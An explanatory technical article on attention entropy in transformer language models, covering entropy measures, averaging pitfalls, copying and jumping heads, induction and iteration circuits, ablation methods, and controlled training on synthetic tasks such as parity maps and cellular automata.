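# Attention entropy during training, and whether attention heads specialise into near one-hot patterns

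## What attention entropy measures

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks whose attention heads take weighted averages of information from the positions in a sequence. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights. It is highest when the weights are even and zero when one position has all the weight. Heads typically start training with almost even weights. Some end training with nearly all their weight on a single position, which makes their weights near one-hot (a one-hot vector has a single one and zeros elsewhere).

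The change to a near one-hot pattern is interesting because the head then resembles a step in a program that reads from a specific position. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed heads in small language models shift from spreading attention roughly evenly to picking out the previous token, or an earlier token to copy, around the time the models became able to continue a repeated string. Such changes are easier to interpret on sequences produced by an explicit rule, known as structured data, because the rule determines which positions matter for each prediction. Examples are Markov chains (each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones), cellular automata (rows of cells update from their neighbours) and formal languages (strings follow a grammar).

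A fall in entropy on such data may mean that the model has learned the rule. It may also come from the softmax function that produces the attention weights, from the optimiser that adjusts the model's parameters, or from heads that put their weight on an unimportant token. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the entropy includes and leaves out.

### How an attention head works

A language model receives its input as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in synthetic tasks, single symbols. An embedding table turns each token into a vector. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Each part adds its output for a position to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,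 Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each position's vector into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. To decide how much weight position i gives to position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key vector. The result is a logit, zᵢⱼ. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one:

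aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ)

In a language model, the sum runs only over positions up to and including i, since the model must predict the next token without seeing it. Programmers enforce this with a causal mask, which replaces the logits of later positions with a very large negative number, such as the −10¹⁰ that *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives as an example, so that their weights become effectively zero. Every visible position keeps a weight above zero because the exponential of a finite number is positive, so softmax with finite logits can produce a near one-hot pattern but not an exact one.

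The head uses the weights to average the values, rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, then multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds W_O rᵢ to the residual stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues regroup these steps into two circuits. The query and key matrices affect the head only through their product, W_QᵀW_K, called the query-key circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The value and output matrices act only through the product W_O W_V, called the output-value circuit, which determines what the head outputs given its attention weights. They suggest a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice, recording all the attention weights the first time and holding them at those values the second time. In a transformer without MLPs (and ignoring normalisation, as they do), the second run is a purely linear function of the tokens.

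The split between a head's query-key and output-value circuits also limits what the head can do. For example, a head can look back at "keep" and raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key circuit pairs "keep" with "in" or "at", and the output-value circuit pairs "keep" with "mind" or "bay". Neither circuit handles all three words together, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

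### Entropy, and other measures of sharpness

Take one position that sees n tokens, and call its attention weights p₁ to pₙ. Its attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of those weights:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

With natural logarithms, the unit of H is the nat. H is zero when one token has all the weight. It reaches its maximum, ln n, when each of the n visible tokens has weight 1/n. For 64 visible tokens, the maximum is 4.16 nats.

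The exponential of the entropy is often easier to interpret. *CRISP* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a method for speeding up attention over long texts, uses exp(H) as the effective number of tokens that a head attends to, which is 1 for one-hot weights and n for even weights over n tokens. For example, even weights over three tokens give an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats, and an effective number of 3. If a rule makes three positions equally relevant and a single head covers all of them, the head's entropy should therefore settle near 1.10 nats rather than zero.

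Researchers also use other measures, the simplest being the largest weight. It is enough to tell whether a pattern is near one-hot, but it ignores how the remaining weight is spread. Another is H divided by ln n, which ranges from 0 to 1. The Rényi-2 entropy, H₂ = −ln Σⱼ pⱼ², squares the weights, so a long tail of tiny weights affects it much less than it affects H.

The Rényi-2 entropy, H₂, is directly linked to training. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Jacobian of the softmax, the matrix of derivatives of each weight with respect to each logit. Its diagonal entries are pⱼ − pⱼ², which add up to 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², or 1 − exp(−H₂). This sum is 0.98 for even weights over 64 tokens and zero for one-hot weights. A small shift in the logits therefore changes a sharp head's weights much less than an even head's. Ostmeier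 and colleagues point out that the size of an actual training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, so the sum measures how sensitive the weights are to the logits, but not how far training will move them.

### One logit above the rest

A simple case shows how these measures behave. Suppose that one token has a logit Δ higher than all the others, and that the others are equal. The favoured token then has weight

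p = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + n − 1)

and the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(n − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the weight falls on the favoured token. The last term is the remaining weight multiplied by the entropy of a uniform distribution over the other tokens.

| Visible tokens | Logit gap Δ | Largest weight | Entropy H (nats) | exp(H) | H / ln n | Rényi-2 entropy (nats) |
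|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0.02 | 4.16 | 64 | 1.00 | 4.16 |
| 64 | ln 63 ≈ 4.14 | 0.50 | 2.76 | 15.9 | 0.66 | 1.37 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 0.74 | 2.34 | 10.4 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

With 64 tokens, a logit gap of ln 63 between one token and the 63 others gives that token exactly half the weight, yet the entropy is still two thirds of its maximum. The effective number of tokens is 15.9, which poorly describes a head with half its weight on one token. It is this high because the other 63 tokens, though each has a weight below 0.01, together add a lot of entropy. The Rényi-2 version, exp(H₂), is 3.9. With a gap of 8, the other tokens get very little weight, and the head is close to one-hot by all of these measures.

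Scaling up the logits can produce much of this by itself. Doubling every logit in the second row of the table doubles the gap between the largest logit and the rest, which raises the largest weight from 0.50 to 0.98 and cuts the entropy from 2.76 nats to about 0.15. The ranking of the tokens does not change, so entropy can fall a lot just because a head puts more weight on the token it already weighted most.

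Raising a single logit also gives the lowest entropy possible for logits of a given overall size. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound on attention entropy in terms of σ, the product of the largest singular values of two matrices, one built from the query and key weights and the other from the input. The formula above gives exactly their bound when Δ = σ√(n/(n − 1)). For large σ, the bound shrinks roughly like nσ exp(−σ). Low entropy therefore requires large logits, but because the bound falls exponentially, fairly modest growth in the weights can be enough.

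### Why entropies at different lengths do not compare

In the last row of the table the gap is still 8, but the head now attends over 1,024 tokens. The largest weight drops to 0.74 and the entropy rises to 2.34 nats, more than twelve times its value at 64 tokens. The entropy rises because there are more other tokens, each taking a small share of the weight, rather than because the head's preference is weaker.

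Nguyen and colleagues show that, at a fixed logit gap, each background token's weight approaches 1/n as the context grows, so the background as a whole ends up with almost all the weight. With a gap of 8, the favoured token's weight falls to half at 2,982 visible tokens. It would be about 0.02 at 131,072 tokens, which is about the longest input on which they tested accuracy. To keep the weight at 0.98 as the context grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the gap has to increase from 8 to about 10.8. Even then, the entropy rises from 0.19 to 0.24 nats, because the remaining weight is spread over more tokens.

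Dividing by ln n puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 for every input length, but the same value between 0 and 1 represents more effective tokens in a longer input. A normalised entropy of h corresponds to nʰ effective tokens. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports normalised entropies for TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. One of its heads scored 0.22 both on a task with 4 blocks of input and on a task with 35, which corresponds to about 1.4 effective blocks in the first task and 2.2 in the second.

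*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, lists two further variants. One keeps only the k largest weights, rescales them to sum to one and computes their entropy, which removes the tail and much of the dependence on length. The other does the same with the weights on the first 256 visible positions. This keeps the number of positions constant, but if a head put nearly all its weight on position 300, the result would describe only how the small amount of weight on the first 256 positions was distributed.

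With a causal mask, the maximum possible entropy depends on a token's position in the sequence. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entropy is always zero, the second can reach at most ln 2, and the maximum keeps rising with each position. A head that attends evenly at every position of a 64-token sequence has an average entropy of 3.21 nats, while ln 64 is 4.16. Dividing that average by ln 64 gives 0.77, even though the head's attention is as spread out as the mask allows. Dividing each position's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens visible from that position avoids this error, but the first position must be excluded because its logarithm is zero.

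This matters little when following one head through training at a fixed sequence length, but it matters a good deal when comparing models with different context lengths or applying one study's threshold, such as "below 0.5 nats", to another study.

### The order of averaging

A head produces a separate set of weights for every position of every input, so plotting its entropy during training requires some averaging. Computing the entropy of each set of weights and then averaging the results can give a completely different value from averaging the weights first and computing one entropy at the end.

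Suppose a head always puts all its weight on the token matching the current one, and across the dataset this match falls equally often on each of 16 positions. The head's entropy is zero on every input, but its weights averaged over the dataset are 1/16 at each position, and the entropy of that average is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. A head that spread its weight evenly over the 16 positions would give the same value, and the head in the table with half its weight on one of 64 tokens gives almost the same.

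Averaging attention distributions before computing entropy can overstate a head's average entropy but never understate it. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. Gupta and colleagues warn against averaging first for this reason. The difference between the two figures equals the mutual information between the input and the attended position, which measures how much the head's target depends on what it reads. Both figures are zero for a head that always attends to the same position, while the matching head has an average entropy of zero but an entropy of 2.77 nats when its distributions are averaged first. Reporting both figures would distinguish the two kinds of head.

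Published work computes entropy both before and after averaging. Zhai and colleagues define the entropy for each row of attention weights, then average the results. Baherwani and colleagues average first. They use a synthetic task in which each of 16 output bits depends on three fixed bits of a 16-bit input. They average the attention weights over a batch, compute the entropy for each output position, and add up the 16 results. Averaging first probably does little harm in this task, because the relevant positions are the same in every input. On a task where the relevant position changes with the content, the same formula would make a sharp head look diffuse. Summing also raises the maximum to 16 ln 16, about 44 nats, compared with ln 16, about 2.77 nats, for a mean.

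Averaging attention weights over heads or positions before taking the entropy causes similar trouble. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* first averages the weights of all heads in a layer, so eight one-hot heads with eight different targets would give an entropy of ln 8, about 2.08 nats. A head that always attends to the previous token has a different target at every position, so averaging its weights over positions spreads them across the whole sequence. Nguyen and colleagues describe this effect for heads with diagonal attention patterns, where each position's weights are concentrated but their average is not. Computing the entropies before averaging avoids this problem, but too broad an average can still hide a sharp head. With 64 visible tokens, one head at zero entropy and seven at the maximum give a mean of 3.64 nats, and the sharp head would be easy to miss on a plot of the layer's mean.

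### Copying and jumping

Two operations come up whenever researchers explain what sharp heads are for.

In a copy operation, a head's output-value circuit moves a token's identity or content from the attended position to the current one. In the simplest case, attending to a token raises the predicted probability of that same token. Elhage and colleagues test for this using the matrix that maps an attended token to scores for the next one. If the matrix has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive is copying "on average". They regard this as strong evidence rather than proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens when the head attends to them. The boundary of copying is also unclear in practice. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that carry over a mixture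 of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying even though no single token is copied.

A head performs a jump operation, as the term is used here, when it selects a distant position, by offset or by matching content, to fetch information from it. The query-key circuit makes this selection. Selecting by offset ("five tokens back") requires some information about position in the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues explain how this works with sinusoidal position embeddings, which represent each position by sines and cosines of different frequencies. Moving a fixed number of steps along the sequence rotates the embedding, so a query-key matrix that contains the right rotation gives its highest logit to the position at that offset, wherever the current token is. Selecting by content uses information about the tokens, so that the query at the current position resembles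 the key at the matching position. Induction heads use a jump by content to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, then copy the token that followed it.

The entropy of a head's attention weights doesn't show which positions the head attends to. Shuffling the weights among positions leaves the entropy unchanged, so a head that puts all its weight on the previous token and one that puts all its weight on the first token of the text both have zero entropy. Entropy also doesn't measure how far attention reaches, because a head can attend only to nearby positions and still spread its weight evenly among them. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), which studies image transformers, therefore measures distance separately from entropy.

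Attention entropy does not measure what a head writes, because the formula for H does not include the value and output matrices. A token's attention weight can therefore differ greatly from its effect on the output. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measures a token's contribution as its attention weight, times the length of its transformed value vector relative to the output, times the cosine of the angle between the two. In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token was an attention sink (a token that draws much of the weight while adding little content). It received 0.708 of the attention on average and contributed 0.142 of the output. Leaving this token out raised the average attention entropy from 1.21 to 2.61 nats.

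Researchers intervene on a head to find out how it affects the model's output. In ablation, they remove the head's output and measure how much the prediction changes, which tests whether the model needs the head. In patching, they replace the head's activity in one run with its activity in another, such as a run on an intact input or a run of a later checkpoint, and measure how far the prediction moves towards the other run's prediction.

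The choice of what to patch follows the split between the two circuits. Baherwani and colleagues patch only a head's attention weights and keep the receiving model's own values, which isolates the effect of where the head attends. Gupta and colleagues patch the head's whole output before it reaches W_O, which combines the effects of changes in the attention weights and in the values.

Gupta and colleagues also ran ablations on TabPFN-2.5 that show why the interventions are necessary. On a task where the model has to compute a·b + c from three numbers, two heads in the first layer were equally sharp, each with a normalised entropy of 0.22. Removing one of them had an effect about five times larger than removing any other head at any other layer, while removing the second had almost no effect. They conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. The comparison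 supports "not sufficient", but "necessary" is harder to reconcile with their results on the second task, where a head whose normalised entropy never fell below 0.63 in the layers where they measured it had a peak ablation effect nearly half as large as that of the most important head.

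## Circuit studies: what shows that a sharp head copies or jumps

Researchers test whether a sharp head copies or jumps by measuring what its output-value circuit writes and how its query-key circuit selects a position, then ablating the head to see whether the model stops copying. Induction heads are the standard example because they have passed all of these tests in small models, but the evidence is weaker for larger models.

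### Measuring a copy

A head's value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O can be combined with the model's embedding matrix W_E and unembedding matrix W_U to give M = W_U W_O W_V W_E. The entry in row u and column v is how much full attention to token v changes the score of u as the next token, ignoring later layers and normalisation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it as one number.

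*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) builds on the eigenvalue test of Elhage and colleagues. Its copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and around 0 for a random matrix.

A second option is to read the diagonal of M, which holds each token's effect on its own score. The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum, so the two methods agree about the average token, but they can disagree about a particular one. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and M has the rows (5, 2) and (−3, −1). The eigenvalues are about 3.73 and 0.27, which gives a perfect copying score of 1. But attending to the second token lowers its own score by 1, as the diagonal shows, and raises the other token's by 2. The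 diagonal can also mislead, because a head that raised every token's score by the same amount would have a large diagonal but no effect on the prediction, since the final softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Olsson and colleagues avoid that problem with a third score, computed from a head's activity on 25 random tokens. They convert the head's output into next-token scores, subtract the mean, discard the negative values and calculate how much of the remainder goes to the attended token. In small models without MLPs, this third score agreed well with the eigenvalue score.

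All three scores cover only the direct path from the head to the output. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends to the matching word in another language when the model translates. Its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies text literally. They guess that later layers process what the translation head writes. A low copying score is therefore weak evidence that a head does not move a token's content.

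### Measuring a jump

To test for a jump by content, researchers give the model a random sequence twice, so that ordinary word statistics are no help in predicting the second copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses N = 1,000 common tokens and defines a head's induction score as

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σᵢ a(i, i − N + 1),

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, and i runs over the second copy except for its last token. The current token first appeared at position i − N, so position i − N + 1 holds the token that followed it. A head that always puts all its weight there scores 1.

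A head that always attends N − 1 positions back would also score 1 without matching anything, because the target stays at that offset throughout any one test. Repeating the test with other values of N would expose such a head, and so would examining the weights.

To test whether a head matches content, Olsson and colleagues isolate the part of the query-key circuit that compares the current token with the information earlier heads have written at each position about the preceding token. Positive eigenvalues there mean that the head favours positions where the preceding token is the same as the current one. In their small models, the sum of these eigenvalues correlated well with attention to the right position on repeated sequences.

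Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position so that their dot product depends on the offset between them. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes how strongly a head's weights couple it to these rotations. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores had weaker coupling (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads in each model were always in the lowest 7–30% of the coupling distribution. Weak coupling would be expected in heads that select content wherever it occurs, but according to the paper it is necessary, not sufficient, for a head to be an induction head.

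### Removing the head

One mistake in ablating a head is to set a head-sized slice of the layer's final output to zero. The output matrix W_O has already mixed the layer's heads together, so this removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) calls this method naive and does not base its causal claims on it.

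Its protocol, for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, also guards against picking heads that look important by chance. It uses only one part of the data to select the five heads with the largest effect, then compares them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. It also uses an arithmetic task to check whether removing the heads damages copying in particular.

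The choice of what replaces the head's output also matters. Later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), a study of models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, takes that average at each position over prompts without repetition, so the ablation removes what the head does specifically in response to repeated text. The study also analyses the query-key circuit and maps the output-value circuit from token to token, and so applies the full set of tests.

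### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose that a text contains A B and, some way further on, A again. An induction circuit predicts B with two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one place back, to A, and writes A's identity into the residual stream. The position of B now carries information about both tokens.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. Its key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the position of B represents A.
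3. The query and this key match, which gives the position of B a high logit, and the softmax puts most of the weight there. This is the jump.
4. The output-value circuit reads B's own identity from that position and raises the score of B as the next token. This is the copy.

The first head copies each token's identity to the next position. Without that shift, the second head would attend to the earlier A instead of B. A single ordinary layer cannot do both steps, because the attention logit between two positions would have to depend on the token before the attended one, and a first-layer key contains no information about that token.

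An induction head can work perfectly and still have an entropy above zero. If A occurred twice before, followed once by B and once by C, both keys match equally well and the attention weight splits evenly between them, giving an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If A never occurred before, the head has nothing to copy. Elhage and colleagues observed that their induction heads then attended to the first token, so the same head can be sharp whether or not it is copying.

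The same attention pattern can also come from arithmetic on positions instead of from shifting information about tokens. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position. The induction head then adds one to this position and attends there.

In a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how much of each head's usefulness an idealised attention pattern explains. His team replaced the heads' attention scores with hand-written ones in two-layer models without MLPs. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered only about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another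 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

If the circuit works as described, removing previous-token heads should also stop induction, even when the induction heads stay in place. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this in three models with a synthetic induction task. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero when eight previous-token heads were removed, but was 4.40% when matched random heads were removed instead. In OLMo 1B, removing previous-token heads cut accuracy from 1% to zero. The result for OLMoE 1B-7B is less convincing because accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.3%. Accuracy started below 5% in all three models, which makes it hard to tell a specific effect from general damage.

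### The 2022 evidence on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether induction heads explain most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads.

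In models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The paper offers six arguments for a causal link, and they differ a good deal in kind:

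| Argument | Basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Measurements during training, small and large models | Correlational |
| Making induction easier to learn shifts both | A changed architecture, one and two layers | Causal, but for the architecture as a whole |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Ablations, small models only | Causal |
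| Heads that copy random text also translate and match abstract patterns | Examples from a large model | Shows plausibility |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Reverse engineering of small models | Mechanistic |
| Small and large models behave alike | Comparison across sizes | Analogy |

The changed architecture lets each head mix each token's key with the previous token's key in a learned proportion, which supplies the one-place shift without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This shows that access to the preceding token matters for in-context learning, but the change could also help mechanisms other than induction.

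The ablations are the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning only suggestive. They ran no ablations on their larger models, so the evidence there is mainly timing, and they note that other heads that combine information across layers may form during the same period of training.

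The main ablations also froze all attention weights at their original values. When researchers remove a previous-token head under this method, the induction head still attends to the right position, because the frozen weights already reflect the shift. The method therefore measures a head's contribution through its output-value circuit but excludes its effect on where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues also ran full ablations, which include both effects.

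Later ablations suggest that a high induction score does not reliably indicate how much a model depends on one head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models whose induction scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. Removing the top induction head harmed copying more than removing random heads did in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

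Backup heads are a likely reason. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads by their weights and removed a whole group that contained five known induction heads. Those five accounted for only 60.8% of the gain from copying. Other heads in the group had almost no effect when removed one at a time, but they contained redundant mechanisms for the same task. The group ablation replicated in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B. The set of heads that matter is at least fairly stable across texts. Baherwani and colleagues, who also patched attention weights between training checkpoints of Pythia models, found that many of the same heads mattered across different copying samples in Pythia 410M.

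The number of induction heads also depends on whether the model has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a separate component for copying. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, but in a test with 128 tokens they had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13–15.

### Iteration heads: a jump at each step of reasoning

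Where an induction head jumps depends on which tokens match. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) describe a circuit that instead jumps to a calculated position. They studied chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results before its final answer.

In each of their tasks, a state s starts at zero and is updated for each element of an input x₁ … x_L by a rule sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). In the copying task, the new state is the current input element. In the parity task, it is the sum of the inputs so far, modulo 2. In the third task, it is sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1, modulo 11. The model reads the input followed by an end-of-input marker, then writes the states one by one. To write sₜ, it needs sₜ₋₁, which is the token at its current position, and xₜ, which it has to fetch from the input.

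The transformer had two layers with one head each. For the parity of 1 0 1 1, the inputs fill positions 1 to 4, the marker is at position 5, and the correct states 1, 1, 0, 1 fill positions 6 to 9. The model writes the third state from position 7, which holds the second state. The first head attends to the marker and retrieves its position, 5. The first layer's MLP combines this with the current position to get 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second head attends to position 3 and retrieves the input there, a 1. The second layer's MLP adds this modulo 2 to the current state, also a 1, and gets 0.

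The second head always jumps back by L positions, where L is the length of the input. A head with one fixed offset would work for only one length, and the first head lets the jump adapt to the length. For a given length, the second head's attention weights hardly changed with the input values, so they would still look sharp when averaged over inputs of that length, unlike an induction head's weights on ordinary text.

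Cabannes and colleagues forced the attention weights into the ideal pattern and removed all other routes, and accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either the first head's attention to the marker or the second head's attention to the required input, accuracy fell nearly to chance. They also trained a model on copying and then retrained only its second MLP on parity, and the model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The rule could change while the attention pattern stayed the same, so in this setting the pattern is evidence that the model has learned to step through the input, but it can't be used to identify the rule applied at each step.

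The circuit was common but not universal. To detect it, Cabannes and colleagues counted how often a head put more than half its weight on the expected position. The first head almost always learned to attend to the marker, except when all the sequences were very short. The second head varied more, especially in models with small vectors, where it is harder to subtract positions. Some models attended only to every other input. Their first layer could copy each input to the next position in advance, so one position held two inputs. Such a head can be as sharp as the standard one and still fail a test that requires attention to position t.

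A model can compute parity without a jump. A single layer can spread its attention evenly over the input, and the MLP can then compute whether the sum is odd. Cabannes and colleagues found that one-layer models could learn to generate correct chains of states for parity, which shows that a different circuit can produce the same correct outputs.

### Behaviours spread over several heads

Tests on single heads assume that the head is the right unit to study. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that can span several heads. The model's clearest previous-token head, in the second layer, gave only around 60% of its attention to the previous token on average. Several other heads in that layer also gave that token substantial weight.

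Removing one piece of the query matrix strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had paid much attention to them. The heads seemed to read largely different information from those tokens, which may let the layer carry forward more information than one head could. The layer can move information reliably from the previous token even if none of these heads is near one-hot, so judging by the entropy of the clearest head alone would understate how well the model performs this step.

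In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, made up of 100,000 features that each move one kind of information. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread features over heads. Features that performed induction relied mainly on known induction heads and often used nearly the same mixture of them. They presented all their results as preliminary.

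### What heads do on ordinary text

Most of the tests above use repeated random tokens or a single task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on a wide range of text and applies it to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Its main finding is that what a head does on the full range of data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, which qualifies much of the earlier work.

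One head that Luger and colleagues examined was already known for helping to track the width of a line of text. It attends from one newline to an earlier one, as expected. But it also links pieces of words split by the tokeniser, such as "ability" to "interpret", and pieces of years, such as "776" to "1" in 1776. The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours fell into separate clusters, which made Luger and colleagues fairly confident that the head has three unrelated functions. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, they also found a limit that they had not seen in the individual examples. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

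Ablation would not have separated these functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, which shows that the head matters but not what it does.

Another head had seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also helped the model to classify sentiment and to identify the next speaker in a dialogue. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the output-value circuit always copied content from the attended token. The query-key circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with positions where it was about to produce such content. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they had checked only a handful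 of examples and had no description of the matching rule precise enough to test on the rest.

Luger and colleagues see four obstacles to interpreting attention. Researchers do not yet know what the basic units of attention look like, so they study heads as a stand-in. A head can have several functions. Heads may also carry out a function jointly. Even a correctly isolated unit may be hard to describe, because it can compare and move information along many dimensions at once.

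They are more cautious about the third obstacle than Jermyn and colleagues, suspecting that such spreading occurs but saying that they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues found would probably not qualify, since it is already visible in individual heads. The comparison by Jermyn and colleagues suggests spreading in general but does not work out a specific case.

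Luger and colleagues have so far studied jumps by analysing one pair of tokens at a time. This explains why a logit is high but misses any rule that depends on competition among the visible tokens. For example, a head can attend to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind higher logits. Its weights could be near one-hot in both cases.

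## Controlled training on data whose relevant positions are known

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which earlier tokens a head should attend to, so researchers cannot check whether a sharp head attends to the right ones. Baherwani and colleagues therefore added two synthetic tasks to their study of pretrained language models. In both, training stalls until the model learns which positions matter, and biasing the attention towards those positions removes the stall.

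### The linear map and the cellular automaton

In the linear-map task, the model reads a random string x of S bits and then writes S output bits. Each output bit is the parity of s of the input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is Ax mod 2, where row i of the matrix A has ones in the columns of the s input bits that determine output bit i, and zeros elsewhere. Baherwani and colleagues pick A at random for each training run and then keep it fixed, so the relevant positions are the same in every sequence and the model can store them in its weights.

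For example, suppose S = 16, s = 3 and one row has ones in columns 2, 7 and 11. If the input bits there are 1, 0 and 1, their sum is 2 and the output bit is 0. Changing bit 7 to 1 makes the sum 3 and the output 1. The other 13 bits have no effect. A head that attends evenly to the three relevant bits gets an average of 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, which is enough for the MLP to work out the parity. This head has selected exactly the right positions, but its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

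Knowing only part of a row doesn't help a model predict the output bit. A model that knows bits 2 and 7 but not bit 11 can only guess, because bit 11 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the accuracy of a guessed set of positions therefore gives no hint about which of them are correct until they all are. The exception is s = 1, where the output bit is a copy of one input bit. Even a head with evenly spread weights passes on a little of that bit, which training can amplify.

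The second task uses cellular automata. A state is a row of S cells, each in one of C colours. A lookup table gives a cell's next colour from the current colours of the cell and its two neighbours. The model reads T successive states as one sequence. To predict a cell's colour, it needs the colours of three adjacent cells in the previous state, roughly S tokens back. If all the sequences follow one table, the model can memorise it. In the harder version, each sequence follows one of N tables, and the model also has to infer from the earlier states which table applies.

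The order of the three cells matters in the automaton's lookup table, whereas parity depends only on how many bits are 1. Averaging the three colours is therefore not enough, and the model has to use different heads to attend to the cells or encode each cell's position in the value vectors.

### Loss jumps and falling entropy

Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on the linear map with S = 16 and s = 3. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches between sudden drops. When they split the loss by output bit, they found that each drop came from a single bit going from chance to solved, which means the model had learned one row of A. The order and timing in which it learned the rows varied with the random initialisation.

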